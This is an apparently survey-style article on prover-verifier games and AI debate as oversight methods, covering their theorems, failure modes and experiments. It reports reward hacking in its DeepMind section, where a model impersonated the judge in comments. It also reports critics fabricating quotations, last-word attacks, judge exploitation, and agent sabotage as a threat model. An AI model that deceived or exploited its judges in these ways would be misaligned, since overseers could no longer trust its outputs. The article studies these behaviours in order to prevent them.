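Ordinary gradient training updates each network as if the other were fixed, so neither is a leader. Anil and colleagues proved that, on a task of this kind, training still reaches the desired protocol from any starting point where the prover has some chance of sending every available message. In the proof, the verifier learns much faster than the prover, and its outputs always remain slightly uncertain.

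Suppose the prover sends a certificate on half the yes questions. Blanks then come from no questions twice as often as from yes questions, so the verifier says yes to a blank with probability 1/3, and the prover's loss is 0.82. If the prover treats the verifier's behaviour as fixed, it can reduce its loss to 0.55 by always sending certificates. If it anticipates that the verifier would then stop accepting blanks, it does better by sending no certificates, which gives a loss of 0.69.

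The two calculations change the prover's behavior in opposite directions, and a second theorem in the paper shows that a prover that anticipates the verifier's response learns to send only uninformative messages. Slow learning therefore does not by itself make an agent a Stackelberg leader. In a zero-sum game the difference disappears, because small changes by a follower already at its best response hardly affect the leader's payoff. A prover-verifier game is not zero-sum, so a developer has to specify both how fast each network learns and what each update takes into account.

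### Attacking a frozen verifier

Working out how a neural network prover would respond to every change in the verifier takes a lot of computation. Anil and colleagues instead alternated updates to the prover and verifier, then checked whether the resulting verifier was sound.

Training accuracy was not enough to answer that question, because a verifier may learn to recognise what Anil and colleagues call the prover's "tell", an accidental feature of its messages that correlates with the correct answer. If a prover happened to send longer messages on yes questions, for example, a verifier could score well by judging length, but only with provers that followed the same pattern.

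They therefore froze the verifier and attacked it with two forms of best-response testing. In one, they continued training the prover against it. In the other, they used a powerful optimiser to adjust the messages directly to make the verifier as likely as possible to output "yes". For comparison, they also attacked verifiers trained with a fully cooperative prover, whose messages always supported the correct answer.

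The first task was the binary erasure channel, in which a verifier had to recover a bit from one of 16 possible message symbols. The second, FindThePlus, used 10 × 10 images containing a red or blue plus sign. The prover argued that the plus was blue. The verifier could inspect only part of the image, so it needed the prover to tell it where to look. Every verifier accepted all the yes cases. The table shows the share of no cases that each rejected.

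| Task and attack | Trained in the prover-verifier game | Trained with a cooperative prover |
|---|---|---|
| Binary erasure channel, either attack | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| FindThePlus, further training of the prover | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| FindThePlus, direct optimisation of messages | 0.99 | 0.0 |

The paper's column headings call this measure precision, but its captions call it specificity. Specificity must be right, because a verifier that accepts every yes case cannot have a precision of zero.

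In FindThePlus, the trained prover sent the location of the blue plus when there was one and the location of the most convincing patch when there was not. The verifier checked that location and rejected the patch. A verifier trained with a cooperative prover had never needed to check the location it was sent, and the attacks fooled it every time.

These results show that training can produce a sound verifier, but not how reliably it does so. On the binary erasure channel, Anil and colleagues continued training until the frozen verifier passed the tests. On FindThePlus, the verifier's performance under attack fluctuated throughout training, and they report the best checkpoint from the best of four runs. They also used methods that make the verifier less likely to ignore the prover, such as first training the prover to solve the task so that its early messages would be informative. They warn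 that deploying such a system before confirming it has reached equilibrium could lead to unexpected behaviour.

### When small errors break the equivalence

The equivalence between equilibria and good protocols also requires a protocol that never makes a mistake. Interactive proofs usually allow some error, and Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, argue that the equivalence then fails in both directions. They call a protocol valid if its completeness error and soundness error add to less than 1. The completeness error is the highest chance that a yes question is rejected, and the soundness error is the highest chance any prover has of getting a no question accepted.

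In the counterexample, the inputs are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the answer is yes for odd numbers. With probability 5/8, the verifier accepts messages 1 and 2; otherwise, it accepts messages 0 and 1. A prover that sends 1 for odd inputs and 0 for even ones always succeeds on yes questions and 3/8 of the time on no questions. Under the game's rules, no prover can succeed on a no question more than 5/8 of the time. The worst-case errors are therefore 0 on yes questions and 5/8 on no questions, so the protocol is valid. But it is not an equilibrium, because the prover can raise its chance of success on input 2 from 3/8 to 5/8 by sending 2.

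The other half of the proof is meant to show that an equilibrium can be invalid, but it does not work as printed. It has the prover send 3 for input 3, although another of the prover's policies sends 1, which every rule available to the verifier accepts. The underlying problem is still real, and it appears even when messages play no part.

Suppose 60% of programs contain bug A, 20% contain bug B and 20% are correct. For each program, the verifier can test for A, test for B or reject without testing. The table shows how likely two policies are to accept each kind of program.

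| Policy | Bug A | Bug B | Correct program | Verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test for A or B at random | 50% | 50% | 100% | 60% |
| Half the time test for A, half the time reject | 0% | 50% | 50% | 80% |

The second policy has the lowest possible average log loss, because it catches the most common bug every time. But it accepts programs with bug B exactly as often as correct ones, so its errors add up to 1 and it is not valid. The first policy is valid, with errors of 0 and 0.5, even though it performs worse on average.

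Hammond and Adam-Day therefore replace average losses with worst-case losses. The verifier minimises the sum of its worst error on questions whose correct answer is yes and its worst error on questions whose correct answer is no. The prover minimises the first error minus the second. The verifier can also question the prover over several rounds instead of judging a single message. They prove that a protocol in this game is valid if and only if it is an approximate equilibrium with the verifier as leader.

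The proof uses tolerances chosen to match the definition of validity. If a perfect protocol exists, the prover may fall short of its best response by as much as 1 on a scale from −1 to 1, so an approximate equilibrium may still involve many mistakes.

### From the theorem to the experiments

To apply the theorem, a developer would have to minimise the worst-case loss and find an equilibrium with the verifier as leader. Hammond and Adam-Day show that minimising average loss can be enough when problems are sufficiently regular, so that a large sample reveals the worst cases. To make the verifier the leader, the developer should update it in a way that accounts for how the prover will respond, but the exact calculation is intractable for large networks. In their experiments, Hammond and Adam-Day used simpler methods, training both networks by ordinary reinforcement learning on one task and by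 repeated fine-tuning on the networks' own successful attempts on the other. They acknowledge this gap between the theorem and the experiments, and say that nobody should take the methods, in their current form, as a guarantee of safety.

The first task was to decide whether two graphs of about ten points have the same structure. A verifier that could question the prover learned to classify the pairs almost perfectly, and the benefit was greatest for verifiers too weak to solve the task alone. Protocols with a single message, or with two provers, brought no improvement. But the task favours questioning, since a verifier can pick a point in one graph and ask the prover for its counterpart in the other.

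In the second task, GPT-4o-mini judged whether Python programs met their specifications, with GPT-4o as the prover. Half the programs contained a subtle bug. After eight rounds of training, every protocol beat a verifier trained alone, and the two question-and-answer protocols, with one prover or two, improved accuracy the most, by around 11%. The researchers also ran the trained models ten times on each program and counted the programs that the verifier misjudged every time. This measure is closer to the worst-case loss in the theorem, and most protocols did much better on it than the lone verifier.

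The training method, expert iteration, keeps only the attempts in which the verifier reached the correct verdict and fine-tunes the models on them. Suppose a cautious verifier accepts 20% of correct programs and rejects 90% of faulty ones. Only 18% of its correct verdicts are acceptances, although half the programs are correct. Fine-tuning on these attempts trains the verifier to accept rarely. As a side effect, the lone verifier and the verifier in the debate protocol, where a second prover argues for rejection, both drifted towards rejecting almost everything.

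Hammond and Adam-Day greatly reduced the drift by replacing the verifier's verdict with the correct one in some of the training examples. They started with 80% of the examples and steadily lowered the share to zero. This improved the worst-case measure for every protocol, although average accuracy rose for some and fell for others. The lone verifier's average accuracy also rose considerably, so part of the original advantage of interaction came from comparison with a badly trained baseline. The method requires correct answers for the training examples.

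### Training language models to be checkable

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) were the first to train large language models in such a game, in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. The prover solved school mathematics problems in two roles. In the helpful role, it was rewarded for correct solutions that convinced a smaller verifier. In the sneaky role, it was rewarded for incorrect solutions that convinced the verifier. Over successive rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training to fool the verifier, and people given 45 seconds per solution judged the helpful prover's work more accurately.

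The verifier trained first in each round, but it was not a Stackelberg leader because it learned from earlier provers' solutions without anticipating how the next prover would exploit it. Kirchner and colleagues say they have no formal guarantee of finding the equilibrium efficiently. Success also depended on the relative sizes of the prover and verifier, measured by training computation. Training became unstable when the verifier was one ten-thousandth the size of the prover. When they were the same size, the verifier stopped becoming more robust, possibly because the sneaky prover could predict its mistakes.

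Training worked less well with the reward rule that followed the theory more closely. That rule gave the prover the verifier's score whenever the solution suited the prover's role, and a fixed penalty otherwise. Later verifiers trained under it were not consistently harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the helpful and sneaky provers quickly developed different styles, which let the verifier tell them apart without checking the mathematics. Training worked better with a rule that also penalised every solution with a below-average score, although this rule violated the theorem's assumptions.

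The helpful prover was also less accurate than a model trained only to answer correctly, a loss known as the legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoid this loss by first training a solver for accuracy, then training a translator to rewrite its solutions in a checkable form without changing the answers. A sneaky translator argues for wrong answers. Kim and Lee prove that equilibria with the verifier as leader correspond exactly to translators that keep the solver's answer and verifiers that are sound and complete for those translators.

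On school mathematics problems, the solver scored 57.0% and the translator 56.9%, while a prover trained with Kim and Lee's version of the earlier method scored 22.3%. The earlier method may be able to do better than this, because Kim and Lee changed its rewards and training algorithm and stopped training at round 4. They also suggest that letting the prover reason before writing its proof might have helped.

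Accuracy doesn't measure whether the translations are easier to check, and Kim and Lee ran no tests with people. One of their examples suggests they may not be. The problem is to find the total number of books a library lends if it lends 42 one day and three times as many the next. After eight rounds, the faithful translator calculates 3 × 42 = 126 and then answers 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator writes almost the same steps and answers 126. A reader can tell which answer is right only by working out the missing step.

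Even a fixed verifier cannot check claims beyond its knowledge. *Trust but Verify* (2026) used language models as prover and verifier without training either. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, the answers the verifier accepted were hardly more accurate than those it rejected.

If designers can write down the checking procedure, they can commit the verifier to it by programming it in advance. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes one such method, Self-Proving Models, in which a model learns to convince a fixed, hand-written verifier. Soundness must hold against every prover and depends only on the verifier's design. Training affects only how often the model proves its correct answers, so a training run that stops in the wrong place leaves the system less useful but does not make the verifier accept false proofs.

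## Debate: from a proof about optimal play to a trained model

Debate is a proposal for handling tasks where nobody can write a checking procedure in advance, which include much of the work people want from advanced AI. Two models argue about an answer before a judge, and training rewards the model that convinces the judge. The judge is weaker than either model and may be a person or a smaller language model. It could not find a subtle error alone but may recognise one when the opposing model points it out. Debate is mainly a training method, so a developer can later use the trained model's answers without running any debates.

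### What optimal play achieves

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) bases its proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". One of its examples is counting primes. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. She has to say how many of the 26 are in each half of the range. The true numbers are 15 and 10, so at least one of hers is wrong, and Bob points to it. Alice then divides that half in the same way. After seven rounds they are arguing about a single number, such as 91, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. For a range of a million numbers, 20 rounds are enough.

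Irving and colleagues proved that if the judge can carry out any polynomial-time computation, the usual standard for feasibility, optimal play in a debate gives the right answer to every problem in PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if solving them takes an astronomical amount of time. Without a debate, a judge who checks one model's answers can handle only NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check.

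The theorem concerns ideal players. Irving and colleagues hoped that every Nash equilibrium would be honest and that self-play would find one, but they proved neither. They also had no firm argument that debaters who play almost optimally are honest.

"AI safety via debate" reports one experiment with machine debaters. One player argued for the correct digit in a handwritten image and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing single pixels to a judge who could not see the rest. The judge identified 59.4% of digits from six random pixels, but sided with the honest player on 88.9% of images when the players chose the pixels. The players were not trained. They chose their moves by searching through possible games, so the result approximates optimal play but does not show whether training would produce it.

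### When honest debaters forget how to expose lies

Irving and colleagues also described how training might cycle. Both debaters learn to be honest and to expose lies. Once neither lies, they forget how to expose lies. One of them then starts lying again and wins for a while.

A small game shows why rewards may not prevent this. The table gives Alice's chance of winning.

| | Bob can expose lies | Bob has forgotten how |
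|---|---|---|
| Alice is honest | 50% | 50% |
| Alice lies | 10% | 80% |

Alice is honest in every Nash equilibrium of this game. If she lied even occasionally, Bob's best response would be to expose every lie, and she would then do better by being honest. But while Alice is honest, Bob wins half the time whether or not he can expose lies, so his reward does nothing to preserve that skill. If the share of lies he can expose drifts below 3/7, or about 43%, Alice does better by lying.

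Training Bob against a pool that includes older, dishonest versions of Alice would reward him for keeping the skill. Irving and colleagues suggest such a pool but note that it does not always work and is not always needed. For example, the first version of the Go program AlphaGo used one, but later versions did not.

### Lies that neither debater can locate

The prime-counting debate works only if Bob can tell which half of Alice's claim is false. Suppose instead that Alice claims a very large number *N* is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can quickly test whether *N* is prime and learn that it isn't, but finding its factors would take far too long. Alice divides the numbers up to the square root of *N* into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor of *N*. Exactly one of these claims is false. Bob can only guess which, so he challenges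 a true claim nine times out of ten. If each round divides the chosen range into ten again, he has one chance in a thousand of picking the false claim in all of the first three rounds.

This is the obfuscated arguments problem. An ideal Bob would find the factor and win, but a Bob with feasible computing power could almost never beat a lie of this kind, so the rewards no longer favour honesty. Better training cannot fix this, because the problem is in the game that players with limited computing power face. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) note in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that obfuscated arguments also arose naturally in earlier experiments.

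*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) offers one solution, with protocols in which an honest debater can win using a polynomial number of steps, even against a liar who uses exponentially many. However, the debaters have to write out the complete argument in a form that people can judge. For a large piece of software, that would mean documenting how and why every part works.

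### Prover-estimator debate

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) announced a protocol in which the debaters again examine a small part of the argument, but Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, answers the question and divides her argument into a few subclaims. Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She divides that subclaim into smaller ones, Bob estimates their probabilities, and they continue until a human judge can settle the matter.

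In each round, Alice earns

*weight* × *direction* × (*new result* − *old estimate*).

The direction is 1 if she said Bob's old estimate was too low, −1 if she said it was too high, and 0 if she accepted it. To get the new result, the protocol draws answers to the subclaims at random according to Bob's new probabilities, then records 1 if the larger claim follows from those answers and 0 if not. In the last round, the human verdict replaces this result. Bob loses whatever Alice gains. If Bob gives a claim a probability of 0.9 but his estimates for its parts imply 0.6, Alice earns an average of 0.3 times the weight for saying 0.9 was too high.

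In the factoring example, Bob can give each of Alice's ten claims a probability of 0.9. If Alice says that one of these probabilities is too low, she gains 0.1 the nine times out of ten that the claim is true and loses 0.9 the other time, so her average gain is zero. She can come out ahead on average only by knowing something that Bob's probabilities leave out, and neither of them knows where the factor is.

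The guarantees for honest provers need two conditions. The first is provability, which means that some policy available to Alice answers the question and all its subclaims correctly. The second is stability. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. A proof with ten necessary steps has ρ = 10, because ten 2% risks can add up to 20%. The conclusion that most studies support a drug is more stable. If two thirds of the studies are favourable, a quarter of those would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ = 4, and a 2% risk of error in each study gives at most an 8% risk for the conclusion.

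Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two main theorems about a debate of depth *d*, the number of times Alice's argument can be divided. The first has two parts:

- **Completeness:** if both conditions hold, an honest Alice can earn at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average, however powerful Bob is.
- **Soundness:** whatever Alice does, some Bob with moderately more computing power than hers can hold her average payoff to *s*/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η, where *s* is the share of questions she answers correctly and η is a small tolerance.

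Soundness does not require stability, so although a true argument may lose if it is unstable, the protocol does not reward false ones. The second theorem treats Alice as a Stackelberg leader and Bob as the follower, and shows that in every approximate equilibrium Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly. Here ε now limits how far the players and the two conditions may fall short of the ideal.

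That standard is demanding. With ρ = 4 and *d* = 3, an honest Alice's guaranteed payoff is 1/256. To guarantee fewer than 10% wrong answers, ε must be 0.02, so each condition may fail on at most one question in 12,800. The bound on Bob's extra computation also grows quickly, because it contains a factor of 2 to the power 3*q*, where *q* is the number of subclaims. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten.

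The theorems suggest a way to check training without an answer key. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a developer can tell whether training has succeeded from Alice's average payoff, because it falls below a known threshold if she cannot support her answers. In the example above, the developer would have to distinguish an average of 0.0039, for an Alice who is always right, from about 0.0035, for one who is right 90% of the time. If payoffs had a standard deviation of 0.1 across debates, measuring the average with a standard error of 0.0001 would take about a million debates.

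A low payoff for Alice is a more reliable signal than a high one. Completeness holds against every Bob, so a payoff below the threshold means either that Alice is not playing the best honest strategy or that one of the conditions has failed. Soundness guarantees only that a good enough Bob exists, and the proof constructs him using the true answers, with a procedure that nobody could run in practice. Against a badly trained Bob, Alice might earn more than 0.0039 with false answers, so a high payoff is weak evidence that her answers are true until the developer has shown that Bob is close to his best response. For this reason, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice.

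The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper was wrong because of how it defined stability, and three of the coauthors found and corrected the error. *An Alignment Safety Case Sketch Based on Debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) relies on a protocol that requires a similar stability assumption.

There is little evidence yet about whether language models can learn the protocol. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried it with Llama models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on questions about long texts, updating the estimator five times as often as the prover. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed near 60%, and its prover hardly changed from its starting policy. In a debate from the 3-billion-parameter run, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimates were all close to 0.5. Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a structural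 mismatch between the incentives and gradient-based training. But a run in which the prover hardly learns can't show where learning would lead. They also trained the estimator on labels from stronger models instead of the zero-sum reward, which changed the game.

### Google DeepMind's experiment

Simpler forms of debate have been easier to train. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) found that debate training raised a judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, while training a model to persuade the judge without an opponent did not. But the debaters argued for assigned answers, so the experiment could not show whether debate teaches a model to choose correct ones.

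Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026). RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback) trains a model on rewards from an AI judge. A single model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both debaters. Alice solved competition mathematics problems and Bob criticised her solutions. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which the researchers never updated. It could solve 66.7% of the held-out problems itself. Alice started slightly below that and soon passed it.

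The judge gave eight verdicts on each debate. If six favoured Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. The researchers had the correct answers but, in debate training, used them only to measure the results. They compared debate with training Alice with the judge but without Bob, and with rewarding her for correct answers.

| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems | Training runs |
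|---|---|---|
| Judge, without Bob | 72.6% | 3 |
| Judge, after Bob's critique | 74.7% | 4 |
| Correct answers | 77.3% | 1 |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the other two methods. More importantly, Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak when she trained with Bob, whereas without him it fell after the peak even as her reward kept rising. On a real task without an answer key, a developer could not see when accuracy had peaked and so would not know when to stop.

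Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and about 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth. When most solutions are correct, a high coefficient is harder to achieve than high accuracy. Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are correct. A judge that accepts 70 of those and rejects 15 of the 25 wrong ones is right 85% of the time and has a coefficient of 0.58. If Alice learns to persuade the judge, so that it accepts 74 correct solutions but rejects only 3 wrong ones, its accuracy falls only to 77%, while the coefficient drops to 0.24. In the experiment, the coefficient declined steadily without Bob and remained stable for much longer with him.

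When Alice had no opponent, she misled the judge by inserting comments in her solutions that impersonated the judge or Bob. She did this in about 90% of cases by 30% of the way through training and in almost all by 60%. She also used authoritative language and declared problems flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500. Under debate, Alice still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed, but late in training she did not show the same hacking behaviour.

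The gain in peak accuracy is less certain than the contrast in behaviour. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak was higher, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because they treated several attempts at the same problem as independent. The 45% figure also depends on a single run that rewarded correct answers.

Debate's slower learning complicates the comparison. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter of its value for debate to keep the two-player training stable, and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions, so debate took longer to reach its peak. Slower changes to Alice's policy alone could also have delayed reward hacking. The three runs without Bob differed only in their random seeds, so comparing debate with them doesn't separate this effect from Bob's influence.

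### Checking for cycles

Steady win rates can hide cycling, so Kenton and colleagues also used cross-play, pairing each version of Alice with versions of Bob from up to 5% of the training run earlier or later. Later versions of Alice did better against a fixed Bob until about 40% of the way through training, and later versions of Bob did better against a fixed Alice until about 25%. After those points, they found no consistent improvement and no clear cycles.

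This is good evidence that neither debater was still learning to beat its recent opponents, but it might not reveal the forgetting that Irving and colleagues feared. In the small game above, an honest Alice wins half her debates whether or not Bob can still expose lies, so pairing him with other honest versions of her would show no change. To detect the forgetting, a developer would have to pair late versions of Bob with an Alice who lies.

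### A critic that wins whatever Alice writes

Debate did not work until the researchers put limits on Bob. In preliminary runs without word limits, his critiques grew longer and he won on almost every problem. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, report that accuracy then collapsed. If Bob wins whatever Alice writes, her reward does not depend on whether she is right, and she cannot learn from it.

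Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this, although with 150 words Bob became more aggressive and occasionally dominated. The limits also prevented him from explaining subtle errors fully. Kenton and colleagues think that models trained through debate will probably exploit the judge unless developers restrict the players.

Bob's reward explains much of his behaviour. The default instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, but he earned more whenever the judge rejected Alice's answer, even if that answer was right. He often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. Irving and colleagues had hoped for an equilibrium in which both debaters tell the truth. The DeepMind team needs only Alice's first answer to be correct, and discards everything else when it deploys the model. Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare Bob to a highly motivated defence attorney, and say the protocol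 can be working as intended even when he lies.

Rewards also overrode the researchers' instruction to Alice to give wrong answers. She followed it at first, but during training she reached a peak accuracy similar to that of ordinary runs. Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test, since training may override an instruction more easily than a learned goal.

Another experiment tested more directly whether the truth is easier to argue for. With Alice's solutions fixed, Bob learned to classify them as correct or incorrect with reasonable accuracy. But when his reward instead depended on convincing the judge of the correct verdict, he improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge was too inconsistent or too hard to sway.

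Letting Alice reply to Bob helped when the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than 50 words. With this judge, Bob fabricated quotations from Alice's solution, and the judge often believed him. Adding a rebuttal made the judge more reliable and brought Alice's accuracy almost to the level she reached with the standard judge. Her rebuttals were not especially careful, though, and she learned to use capital letters and to accuse Bob. For models that had not trained in debate, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), found that debate improved on one-sided persuasion only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. Weak judges may therefore benefit most from extra rounds, but only if they can follow the argument.

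### A study in which the judge became less reliable

In *RL on Debate Games Shows Proposal Accuracy Uplift Alongside Judge Hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained a proposer and a critic on mathematics problems. With the weaker of two judges, the proposer's accuracy rose more than it did without a critic, though less than it did with rewards for correct answers. But in the four-turn version, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions.

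The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. It also learned to call a solution correct in its first critique, then attack it in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The same pattern appeared with a stronger judge, but took longer to emerge.

The proposer's accuracy can keep rising under such a judge if correct answers still receive more reward than wrong ones. Suppose the judge at first accepts 90% of correct solutions and 40% of wrong ones, and later accepts only 20% and 5%. If three quarters of the solutions are correct, the share of correct verdicts falls from 82.5% to about 39%. The proposer then loses most debates, but still wins four times as often with a correct solution as with a wrong one. Wells and colleagues subtract the average reward across attempts at the same problem from each attempt's reward, so training still pushes the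 proposer towards correct answers. This push stops only when acceptance no longer depends on correctness, as when Bob won almost every debate in DeepMind's preliminary runs.

| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B, or the same model as the debaters |
| Problems | Similar to a difficult US competition, the AIME | Harder levels of the MATH benchmark |
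| Room to improve at the start | Considerable | Little, until the researchers limited the debaters' reasoning |
| Limit on each critique | 50 to 150 words | 768 tokens, or several hundred words |
| Random seeds or settings | Several | One seed |
| Judge during training | Stable for much longer than without a critic | Rejected more and more correct solutions |

Kenton and colleagues emphasise the third and fourth differences. They think the Qwen model had already nearly mastered its problems, so Wells and colleagues had to weaken it artificially by limiting its reasoning. Wells and colleagues blame the rules, which always reward the critic for a rejection and give it the last word. But Bob had the same incentive and also spoke last in DeepMind's main experiment. The length limit is a more likely explanation, because DeepMind's critic exploited the judge when there was no such limit. The studies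 differ in too many ways to settle this. Both teams agree that a critic will exploit a weak judge if the rules let it, and Wells and colleagues warn that preventing one such strategy may only expose a subtler one.

The researchers also disagree about whether the critic needs training. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) approximated training by generating up to 20 answers and keeping the highest-scoring one. On ten programming problems, choosing answers by the judge's verdict alone produced answers that won more often but were less accurate. Adding an untrained critic reversed the loss of accuracy, and optimising the critic as well brought no statistically significant gain. But in DeepMind's preliminary runs, fixed critics did no better than no critic, and the team concluded that Bob has to train alongside Alice.

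The two findings may be compatible. Selecting from 20 answers can only find tricks the proposer already uses occasionally, whereas reinforcement learning can develop new ones that a fixed critic has never encountered. But ten problems and some preliminary runs are weak evidence for either conclusion.

### Learning what an unknown judge will accept

Most debate theory assumes that the players know how the judge decides. In training, they have to work this out from verdicts. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) treats this as an online learning problem. In each round, the proposer answers a new question, and the debaters exchange arguments and see the judge's verdict but never the true answer. They know only that the judge follows one of a given set of rules. The goal is to make few mistakes over the whole sequence.

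Lechner and colleagues show that competition can prevent debaters from learning. In some of the problems they construct, opposed debaters cannot learn the right answers, but cooperating debaters can after a constant number of mistakes. Cooperating debaters can choose the arguments whose verdicts reveal the most about the judge, whereas opposed debaters choose arguments to win. Even if the equilibrium is honest, opposed debaters may never reach it, because the debates that would lead to it never take place.

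A designer cannot simply reward debaters for cooperating in this way, because counting their mistakes requires knowing the true answers. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters for honesty, but warned that without an independent definition of honesty, the two could collude on consistent lies. Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that even ordinary debate gives an accurate signal only if both models are trying to win.

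A judge's errors can also cause a disproportionate number of mistakes by the debaters. For any constant *d* above 1, Lechner and colleagues construct a problem in which the best deterministic learner makes at most *d* mistakes if the judge is always right, but any learner can be forced to make a number of mistakes proportional to *dk* if the judge is wrong in *k* rounds. Suppose *d* is 10 and the judge is wrong in 200 of 10,000 rounds, or 2%. Ignoring constant factors, the debaters can then be forced to make about 2,000 mistakes, an error rate of 20%. A comparable calculation for ordinary online learning, where the learner sees an answer after every round, gives about 255 mistakes. These worst cases do not predict how often a trained language model will be wrong, but they rule out any general guarantee that a debater will become nearly as accurate as its judge.

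## What a developer must show before relying on incentives

Without a general guarantee, a developer who wants to rely on debate has to argue that a particular system is safe for a particular use. The fullest published outline of such an argument is *An Alignment Safety Case Sketch Based on Debate*, from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. The system in the sketch is hypothetical, and much of the evidence the argument needs does not exist yet.

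In the sketch, an AI company uses an agent for its own research, and the agent is somewhat better at this work than people. Buhl and colleagues focus on the risk of sabotage, such as faked data or false results. The company trains the agent through debate, then runs it for about 12 hours at a time in a datacentre with no outside connection. In each run, the agent does one to two weeks of human work and writes it up as a research paper. The company checks the paper in several debates, uses it only if it passes all of them, and resets the datacentre.

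### Four claims

The argument has four claims, each with its own evidence and gaps. In the first claim, a global equilibrium means that neither debater could get more reward by switching to any other policy, however different.

| Claim | Proposed evidence | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game | A proof that suitable policies exist, signs of convergence, and evidence that the models are not passing up rewards | No known way to get the evidence about missed rewards |
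| In any such equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a small share of cases | A proof about the debate protocol, and trial debates that test human judges | Systematic human errors, and arguments that small mistakes can overturn |
| That share stays small in use | Continued training on the agent's work | Works only where a few mistakes can do little harm |
| An agent that is wrong this rarely cannot cause unacceptable harm | Analysis of possible attacks, and a calculation of how many bad actions to expect | Sabotage too subtle for the judge, and coordination between sessions |

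The second claim covers every approximate equilibrium, so it also covers the problem of equilibrium selection. If the debaters could settle on a bad equilibrium, as the stag hunters do when they both hunt hare, the claim would be false however well training had gone. The last claim goes beyond the five links from rewards to behaviour in use, and is needed because even a successful debate protocol leaves some wrong answers.

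Nobody can check the agent's answers directly, so Buhl and colleagues compare them with those of an imaginary exhaustive debate, in which human judges consider every possible line of argument. A developer would prove that the equilibrium gives almost the same answers as the exhaustive debate, then argue that the exhaustive debate is nearly always right. That second claim might be false, because an experienced researcher's sense of which experiment is worth running may be correct but impossible to break down into steps that a judge can check. A debater could also use a word in different senses in two subclaims, and a judge who sees only one of the subclaims would not notice. Prover-estimator debate, the protocol the sketch uses, does not penalise this.

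The judges' mistakes are another difficulty. Random errors should cancel out over many debates, but training will teach the agent to exploit any bias the judges share. Buhl and colleagues expect reliable human judgement to be one of the hardest parts of the case to secure.

### Has training reached equilibrium?

To support the claim about training, the developer has to show that suitable policies exist, that training has reached a local equilibrium, and that this equilibrium is also an approximate global one.

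Buhl and colleagues require that the estimator, Bob, need at most a polynomial factor more computing power than the prover, Alice, because policies that play well are useless if no practical computer could run them. They would support this with a proof, but left open whether anyone could construct such debaters efficiently. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have since published a proof, but it does not settle that question because it constructs Bob from the true answers.

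In a local equilibrium, neither debater can gain by changing its policy slightly. As evidence of this, Buhl and colleagues propose showing that further training brings smaller and smaller improvements and that the outputs look roughly reasonable. This evidence is easy to collect but weak, because reward curves also look flat when policies cycle. Cross-play, which DeepMind used in its debate experiment, gives better evidence.

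The hardest thing to show is that a local equilibrium is also a global one. Suppose Bob wins half his debates with general criticism. If he learned to check every line of Alice's algebra, he would win 70% of them, but his first clumsy attempts win only 40%. Each small shift towards checking lowers his reward, so training reverses it. He never reaches the policy that would gain him 20 percentage points, even though his reward curve is flat and his critiques look sensible. Nothing discourages Alice from making the errors that Bob has not learned to find.

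Buhl and colleagues give three reasons a developer might offer for thinking that this has not happened, and say how weak each one is at present:

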